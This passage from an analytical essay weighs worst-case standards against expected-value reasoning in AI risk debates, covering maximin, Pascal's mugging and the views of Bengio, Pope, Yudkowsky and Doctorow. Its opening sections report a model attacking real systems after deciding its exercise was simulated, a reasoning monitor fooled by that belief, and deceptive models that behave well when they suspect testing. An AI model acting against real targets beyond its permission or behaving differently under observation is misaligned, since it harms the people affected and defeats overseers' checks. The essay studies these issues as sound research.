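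The difference comes mainly from the first factor. In most of the transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. In all four incidents, a hacking exercise that the prompt described as sealed off was connected to the open internet by mistake. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, and that may well be true. But someone about to run a hundred hacking exercises with the same mistake could not conclude that their risk is low because only four incidents were found in 481 million transcripts.

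Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed the problem either. Its testers had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. AISI describes a similar limit in its own tests of whether models sabotage safety research. It says good results are "not sufficient to conclude" that models will never do this in real conditions, because they may behave differently when they recognise a test and testers can try only a limited number of scenarios.

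A record also includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. One kind of monitor, which looks for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

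This affects the third factor, which has to be the chance that the monitor misses the failures that actually occur. If a monitor catches 99% of misbehaviour on a standard test, multiplying the risk by 0.01 could greatly understate it, because the monitor may do worse on those failures. For example, if models tend to misbehave after convincing themselves that nothing is real, and the same reasoning convinces the monitor, it may miss most of them.

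A clean record is good evidence of low risk when the agent will keep doing the same work for the same kinds of people, the record is long compared with the planned use, someone would have noticed a failure, and nobody is looking for ways to make the agent fail. A company that has used an agent to sort its own archive for a year without trouble can reasonably expect the next year to go the same way. It would need new evidence before using the agent to process invoices from strangers.

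### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Testers may be able to estimate the chance of a failure without finding an example. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team, the people or programs that search for bad inputs, as a random process that produces inputs. Even if the team found nothing, each attempt may still have had a small chance of success, which matters when an agent is used far more often than it was tested. If an agent fails on one input in a billion, a million tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a billion uses have a 63% chance of triggering it.

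To estimate such small probabilities, researchers would have to look inside the network. Suppose an agent acts catastrophically only if 20 internal features are strongly active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40},$$

which no amount of sampling could measure. If they always occur together, it is 1%. Almost everything depends on how the features are related.

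One simple method that the researchers consider starts with a bell-shaped distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer of the network changes it. They explain that this can go wrong when the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer and the second layer computes the same answer again and checks whether the two match. The answers always match, but a method that doesn't track where the first one came from treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

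The estimates may not need to be very accurate to tell a deceptive model from an honest one. A deceptive model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will sometimes misjudge whether it is being tested. It should therefore attempt something catastrophic far more often than an honest model would by accident, even if both rates are too low for testers to observe.

One serious obstacle is that researchers need a reliable way to recognise a catastrophic action. Another is that a future input the testers can't imagine or produce might trigger a deceptive model. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledged that its methods hadn't yet beaten importance sampling, an established technique that tests unusual inputs more often and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the first two factors, and only for the inputs the researchers had chosen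 to model.

### Reporting a worst case and deciding by it

People can estimate a worst case without making it their decision rule. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous hostile users could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of open models already available.

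These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. The researchers had estimated how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss, though a better-funded attacker might make it more dangerous. OpenAI then considered how much such a model would add to what attackers already had. If OpenAI had considered only the worst possible outcome, it would have had to ask whether a catastrophe was still possible after release, and no test of this kind could have ruled one out.

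The worst case for Astra was at first only a possibility. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. This claim is much weaker than saying Astra had reached that level, and it includes no probability. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. While it investigated, the company acted as if Astra had reached the Critical level, which was a mildly pessimistic choice.

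In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and then began to release it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. A company using maximin is unlikely to have released the model after this finding, since severe harm was still possible. OpenAI instead tried to reduce the first and third factors by limiting who could create a dangerous situation and adding safeguards. Limiting access does more against malicious users than against a model that acts without permission, which OpenAI lists as a separate route to harm.

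The US government once required officials to report worst cases. Under a 1978 regulation from the Council on Environmental Quality, agencies that lacked important information about a project's environmental effects, and couldn't get it at reasonable cost, could go ahead only if they analysed the worst case and indicated how probable it was. In 1983, a federal appeals court applied the rule to a planned oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, and held that officials should have analysed the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo.

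The council dropped the requirement in 1986, complaining that it encouraged endless speculation. The replacement still required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophic effects, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989, in a case about a ski resort, and explained that the underlying law requires agencies to examine environmental harm but does not dictate what they decide. Under either version, officials who had described the loss of the supertanker's cargo could still approve the port.

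## How the two are confused in debates about AI risk

Describing a worst case, as officials did with the loss of a supertanker's cargo, is different from predicting it, but people debating AI can easily confuse the two. A critic can misread a strict standard for AI systems as a gloomy forecast, and someone who wants to stop AI development can treat the lack of a safety guarantee as proof that disaster is coming.

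### Two faulty arguments

In full, the critic's argument is this:

1. Safety researchers demand that AI systems behave acceptably on their worst input.
2. Therefore, safety researchers assume the worst about the future. (This step fails.)
3. Therefore, we can discount their estimates of the risk.

Researchers can hold AI systems to a worst-case standard without expecting a catastrophe or choosing by maximin, though "assume the worst" could mean either. A cryptographer can plan for constant eavesdropping without believing that somebody is always listening. Even if the researchers did choose by maximin, that would be no reason to discount their probability estimates, because maximin doesn't use probabilities.

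The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that people who demand good behaviour on the worst input overestimate the danger. Someone might accept this premise because they think years of looking for failures make failure seem common. Schneier warns that even absurd invented threats leave an audience believing in more risks than before, which gives the premise some support. But the premise is a claim about psychology, and the critic would need evidence for it, such as a comparison of these researchers' past forecasts with what happened. Christiano does not fit the premise well, because his 2021 forecasts were fairly hopeful.

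The size of the discount also matters. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of the wider social harm in the company's table at 20%, and the critic thinks such researchers exaggerate tenfold. The discounted figure is 2%, which is still above the 1.5% at which agent B stops being worth deploying.

The advocate's argument goes in the other direction:

1. Nobody can guarantee that an advanced AI system will behave acceptably on every input.
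2. Therefore, we should assume that it will cause a catastrophe. (This step fails.)
3. Therefore, development must stop.

A system won't necessarily fail just because no one can prove it is robust. Suppose the company has no proof that B is robust, and its engineers think there is a 5% chance that B has a hidden weakness as bad as A's. If there is a 1% chance of an attacker who would find it, the expected damage is 0.05 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 2.5 units, and B's expected value falls from 60 to 57.5. To assume a catastrophe, the company would have to treat both the weakness and the attack as certain, although the chance of both is 1 in 2,000.

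An advocate could repair the argument by adding a forecast that any sufficiently powerful AI without such a guarantee will probably cause a catastrophe. Judging by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares would accept something close to this forecast for superintelligence (AI that is smarter and more capable than people). One reason to accept it is that a capable AI with hostile goals could seek out the worst case itself.

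Another repair is to adopt a decision rule that forbids any option that could end in catastrophe when some other option couldn't. The advocate then only has to assume that catastrophe is possible, not that it will happen. A strict follower of maximin would agree, provided that stopping removes the possibility. Few others would accept the rule, because it also forbids Harsanyi's flight to Chicago. Even Tokson, who defends maximin for AI, supported a law that fell far short of a halt.

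The advocate can also drop the second step and use expected value. If an attack through B's hidden weakness would do more than 120,000 units of damage, the 1-in-2,000 chance outweighs B's 60 units of benefit, and the company should hold B back until it has better evidence. This argument depends on estimates of the damage and the probability, and it fails if either is small enough.

### Pascal's mugging

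Critics of AI safety often make a different complaint, that its arguments are a form of Pascal's mugging. People classify this as a complaint about worst-case thinking, although it concerns expected value. In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that you should live as if God exists, because you could gain infinitely much by it and lose only a little. In the modern version, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. According to the entry on *Pascal's mugging* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, the term requires both very high stakes and a very small probability, but people sometimes misapply it to high stakes alone.

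Suppose your wallet is worth 100 units, the stranger promises $10^{15}$, and you think there is one chance in a trillion that the promise is true. The expected value of paying is

$$10^{-12}\times 10^{15}-100=900,$$

so you should hand over the wallet, which most people find absurd. Under maximin you keep it, because the worst result of paying is to lose 100 units for nothing, and refusing costs nothing.

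If the stranger instead threatens to destroy $10^{15}$ units of value unless you pay, maximin requires you to pay, however unlikely the threat is. By expected value, paying is better by 900 units for both the promise and the threat, and is no longer better in either case if the chance falls to one in a hundred trillion. A critic who accuses somebody of falling for a mugging is therefore saying that they rely too much on expected value. Someone could agree with the critic and still have no view on maximin or on how robust AI systems should be.

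Some people have argued this way about AI. The journalist Dylan Matthews reported that attendees at a 2015 conference on effective altruism thought work on AI risk was enormously important even if its chance of success was arbitrarily small. He objected that nobody can tell a chance of $10^{-15}$ from one of $10^{-50}$. But if a long and happy future is worth $10^{19}$ units, as in Pettigrew's model, the first chance is worth 10,000 units and the second practically nothing.

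*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* counters that being unsure whether AI safety work can succeed is a reason to give it a middling probability, and that Matthews mistook deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. That is reasonable for a question like whether human-level AI is possible, but less convincing for whether a particular $1,000 donation will save humanity, where most people would start from a very low probability. A commenter who had also attended the conference made a similar point and confirmed that people there had used the reasoning Matthews described.

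The most common reply to the charge of Pascalian reasoning is that the probabilities aren't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%, and nobody gave a figure like one in a sextillion. Much smaller risks can also deserve attention. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and notes that most people are glad somebody is dealing with it. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager* was usually happy to ignore a one-off chance of 0.1%, but thought 10% much too high to leave out of a major strategic decision. The two disagree about where the Pascalian range begins, but a 10% risk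 is well outside it on either view.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows that this reply uses the wrong probability. The relevant one is the probability that your action changes the outcome. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

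In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen applied the term "Pascal's mugging", which refers to tiny probabilities, to people who say that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon. When a reader objected, Cohen also had to clarify that he meant the chance that giving money to certain researchers would prevent armageddon.

Whether this version of the charge holds depends on who is acting. Christiano's guess that his research programme might reduce the risk of takeover from 20% to 19.6% implies a 1-in-250 chance of preventing a takeover. If a hundred people shared the credit equally, each would have a 1-in-25,000 chance. *A response to Matthews* quotes an estimate that a volunteer has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of swinging a US presidential election, and few people call campaigning a Pascal's mugging.

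But Christiano's figure is a guess about his own project. A donor should also subtract the chance of making things worse, which Matthews worried about too. If each person also had a 1-in-30,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, the net figure would be 1 in 150,000. The charge applies much less to a government deciding whether to permit a dangerous project than to a donor, because the government's decision may determine whether the project goes ahead.

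### A forecast and a moral priority

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, and their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a prediction. A sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* explains that the prediction is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer would insert "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees.

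With a forecast this pessimistic, the choice of decision rule hardly matters. If the social harm in the company's table had a 95% chance of occurring, the company would deploy nothing under any of the rules it considered. A critic who called the book's argument maximin would mistake a disagreement about the forecast for one about the decision rule, because someone who rejects maximin but believes the forecast should still want to stop.

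Several critics avoid this mistake and attack the forecast directly. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls it an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and finds only a chain of thought experiments. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asks what the prediction depends on. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. None of these objections would affect a worst-case requirement, because it doesn't predict anything.

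Part of the pessimism about AI risk is about what people will do. Kraus recalls a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Someone who accepts his technical arguments could still be more hopeful because they expect governments to try harder.

Bad inputs can legitimately be part of the argument for the forecast. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the worry that training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. The same drives could lead to catastrophe when the AI becomes more powerful or meets inputs unlike those it trained on. This argument can support a prediction because it includes claims about what the AI will want and what situations it will meet. The essay presents the worry as serious, but less alarming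 than Yudkowsky thinks it is.

In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Tobias Baumann uses "worst case" in yet another sense. He proposes that some researchers concentrate on preventing s-risks, which are outcomes with suffering on an astronomical scale. An advanced AI might create suffering as a means to some other goal, or a conflict between AI systems might escalate until one carried out a terrible threat. One possible safeguard is a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that blackmailers could threaten instead of what people really care about.

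Baumann says the choice between this work and ordinary alignment research is mainly moral. People who think preventing severe suffering matters most will favour his proposal, while people who place great value on a wonderful future will tend to favour alignment. He also argues that his goal may be somewhat easier to achieve, because it only requires avoiding certain outcomes, and that very few people are working on it. These are reasons to expect extra work to do a lot of good, but they are irrelevant under maximin, which ignores probabilities.

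In Pettigrew's model, the long and happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long and miserable one. If a donor thinks the misery is more than about a hundred times as bad as the happiness is good, making humanity's survival more likely has a negative expected value. The donor may sound like a pessimist, but this conclusion comes from their moral values, not from a gloomier forecast or a rule other than ordinary expected value.

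Baumann's proposal also doesn't require robustness on every input. Agent A could give away a customer's accounts without causing an s-risk, and an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could cause an s-risk if they ordered it to. A commenter on his essay suspected that the worst failures would come from nearly aligned AI. Baumann replied that a completely misaligned AI could also be dangerous in this way, for instance by fighting aligned ones.

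### Critics of the security mindset

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope comes closer to the subject of robustness in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), where he puts the chance of doom at around 5%. He takes the security mindset to include the claim that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to how hard alignment will be. This claim would connect a standard for systems with a forecast. If people can survive only by building AI that withstands every attack, and nobody knows how to build it, the outlook is poor. The connection depends on two probabilities:

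$$P(\text{catastrophe})\ge P(\text{no robust AI})\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{no robust AI}).$$

You could be 99% sure that nobody will ever build a fully robust AI, but if only one in twenty of those futures ended in catastrophe, the chance of such a catastrophe would be about 5%.

Pope argues that the second probability is low. He says that enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. People with good values try to avoid such situations. An AI that knew its weaknesses and wanted to avoid successful attacks could also protect itself, and he thinks such an AI would be far easier to build than one with no weaknesses. In the company's case, a version of A that knew about the peculiar invoice might refuse to open invoices from strangers. It would then encounter that invoice less often, though it would still fail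 on it.

A defender of the stricter standard could reply that a person who breaks under torture does limited damage, whereas a company may run a million copies of an AI that all fail on the same input. This argument is strongest for systems that face attackers. Pope accepts that users attack deployed models, and that ChatGPT in 2023 failed quickly against a clever user.

His main argument concerns training, where he sees no attacker. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But an alignment technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is, in his view, very close to a full solution, since the training process won't adapt to defeat it. This is Shlegeris's distinction between an adversary and a set of possibilities, and Pope agrees with him that a bad enough failure would create an adversary. A 99% success rate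 is less reassuring the more often developers rely on the technique. If they used it on 70 powerful models and the failures were independent, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one failure.

He is less convincing when he argues that if the security mindset worked well in many fields, more people would be used to it. Its rarity could equally show that other fields don't train people to think about attackers. His comparison with rocket engineering is better. A rocket explodes if you arbitrarily double the size of its fuel tanks, but machine learning often tolerates changes that would ruin a rocket or a cipher. Intuitions from rocketry and cryptography may therefore mislead people about machine learning.

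Pope disputes a strict standard and a pessimistic forecast in the same essay, and he gives reasons against each. He doesn't make the critic's mistake of dismissing the forecast because its supporters hold the standard.

An earlier exchange concerned the same question about attackers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said developers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of correcting an AI's objective after unforeseen bad behaviour. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* interprets him as assuming that nothing powerful will look for flaws in the objective. The disagreement is about what will happen, so LeCun could hold his view whatever decision rule he used.

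### Bengio's route to precaution

Among the advocates, Bengio seems to come closest to confusing the two ideas, in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He writes that rational decision-making means "following scientific decision theory, which leads to the precautionary principle". Standard decision theory recommends maximising expected value, which can conflict with strong versions of the precautionary principle, so he leaves out some steps between the two. He also complains that people who aren't worried can't offer a method for controlling even current AI systems, "much less guarantees".

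Bengio says that any rational decision has to weigh the pros and cons, that humanity could benefit immensely from AI if it solves the problems of control and coordination, and that "even just reducing the probability of catastrophes would be a win". He would slow down and spend the time on safety research, accepting that a cure for cancer would come a bit later. He does not make the advocate's faulty argument that we must assume catastrophe and stop.

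We can test whether expected value supports this by using an example he mentions, in which AI doubles life expectancy but might kill everyone. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average and AI would raise that to 80. Suppose also that going slowly would take two of those years from each person and reduce the risk from 5% to 1%. He takes the 5% from a survey of AI researchers, and the other figures are invented.

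| Option | Chance that everyone dies | Years left otherwise | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build it | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| Race ahead | 5% | 80 | 76 |
| Go slowly | 1% | 78 | 77.2 |

Going slowly is the best option by a small margin, and racing ahead would be better if going slowly left the risk above about 2.6%. Bengio's conclusion therefore depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Counting future generations makes extinction much worse, which strengthens his case considerably. Under maximin, the best option is never to build the technology, which he doesn't recommend.

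Bengio answers the charge of Pascal's wager with the same survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. By Thornley's test this answer is incomplete, because it addresses how large the danger is but not what effect any particular measure would have. Bengio also concedes that such estimates aren't enough to drive policy on their own.

Other passages are harder to classify. He wants special attention for risks like extinction, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal", and asks whether we can take a chance while we aren't sure. This could be a demand for near-certainty, but it also fits a rule from the philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If an expected loss of one unit is worth attention, so is a loss of 6,000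 units with a probability above 1 in 6,000, or a loss of 10 million units with a probability above 1 in 10 million. This rule resembles maximin because a big enough loss warrants attention at almost any probability. But you can still ignore a danger if its probability is low enough, and attention is a much smaller commitment than a ban.

Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, discusses delaying superintelligence everywhere "until alignment has been guaranteed". "Guaranteed" is ambiguous here. It could mean a proof covering every input, in which case the delay could last forever, or it could mean strong evidence, which is an ordinary safety threshold. Neither reading involves assuming that catastrophe will happen.

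One commenter on Pope's essay came much closer to a pure pessimistic rule. They considered arguments about the probability of doom mostly irrelevant to decisions about building transformative AI, because the downside was so extreme that they focused on avoiding it. They added that this makes them look pessimistic, although they are only trying not to mistake a dangerous AI for an aligned one. This position is clear and consistent, but Bostrom's objection to maximin applies to it if every option carries some risk of doom.

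### Four questions for a worst-case claim

None of these writers makes either faulty argument in full. That is weak evidence about how common the arguments are, because people are usually more careful in essays than in conversation, and Matthews heard his examples at a conference. But it does suggest that a reader should look for missing steps before accusing anyone of a fallacy. Four questions help to find them:

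1. Worst over what? The answer might be inputs to a system, states of the world or moral outcomes.
2. What would bring the worst case about? It might be an attacker, a training process, chance, or nothing except the speaker's rule for choosing.
3. What is someone choosing? They might be setting a specification, picking a research project, making a donation or passing a law.
4. Would a probability estimate change the conclusion?

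In the faulty argument, the critic answers the first question by taking the worst case over inputs, then switches halfway through to the worst case over futures. The advocate makes the same switch, and also treats the lack of a proof as if it answered the second question.

In April 2026, Bengio appeared on stage in Montreal with the writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks that current techniques won't lead to intelligence. Doctorow recalls in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026) that Bengio repeatedly called it wildly irresponsible not to take measures against the possibility of dangerous superhuman AI. Doctorow saw this as a new version of Pascal's wager, and he asks how anyone would know when they had lost the bet. He says people have already spent $1.4 trillion trying to build superintelligence, and if it hasn't appeared after another $2–3 trillion, they can always claim that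 more money is needed.

| Question | Bengio | Doctorow's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Worst over what? | Ways that advanced AI could turn out | Ever larger failed attempts to build it |
| What would bring it about? | AI with its own goals, or people misusing it | Investors and companies that never give up |
| What is someone choosing? | Whether to take precautions | Whether to keep spending on AI |
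| Would a probability change the conclusion? | Yes, judging by his essay | Probably |

The third row shows the problem. Doctorow's question is a good one for people who are spending heavily on superintelligence, but Bengio was arguing for precautions against it. Someone could oppose the spending as futile and still wonder what to do if it succeeds. The equivalent question for Bengio would be how he would know that precautions were no longer necessary. His essay suggests that someone would have to show that people can reliably control such an AI, or give a strong argument that the danger is impossible.

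The fourth row depends on whether we use Doctorow's account or Bengio's 2024 essay. In Doctorow's account, the mere possibility of disaster seems to be enough, which would make any estimate of its probability irrelevant. In the essay, Bengio bases his reply to the wager on a probability of 5% and says such figures are "not Pascal's wager territory". Doctorow was summarising a live discussion from memory, so the essay is the better guide. Doctorow's real disagreement with Bengio is about the forecast, since he thinks the danger Bengio describes is unreal and that powerful corporations are the urgent threat.

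Doctorow ends by offering a "side-bet" that doesn't require them to settle this. Both men want countries to build open, auditable digital technology as a public good, Bengio because he fears superhuman AI and Doctorow because he wants independence from American technology companies. Doctorow proposes building it now for his reasons. If the danger from AI still remains afterwards, he promises to help Bengio fight it.
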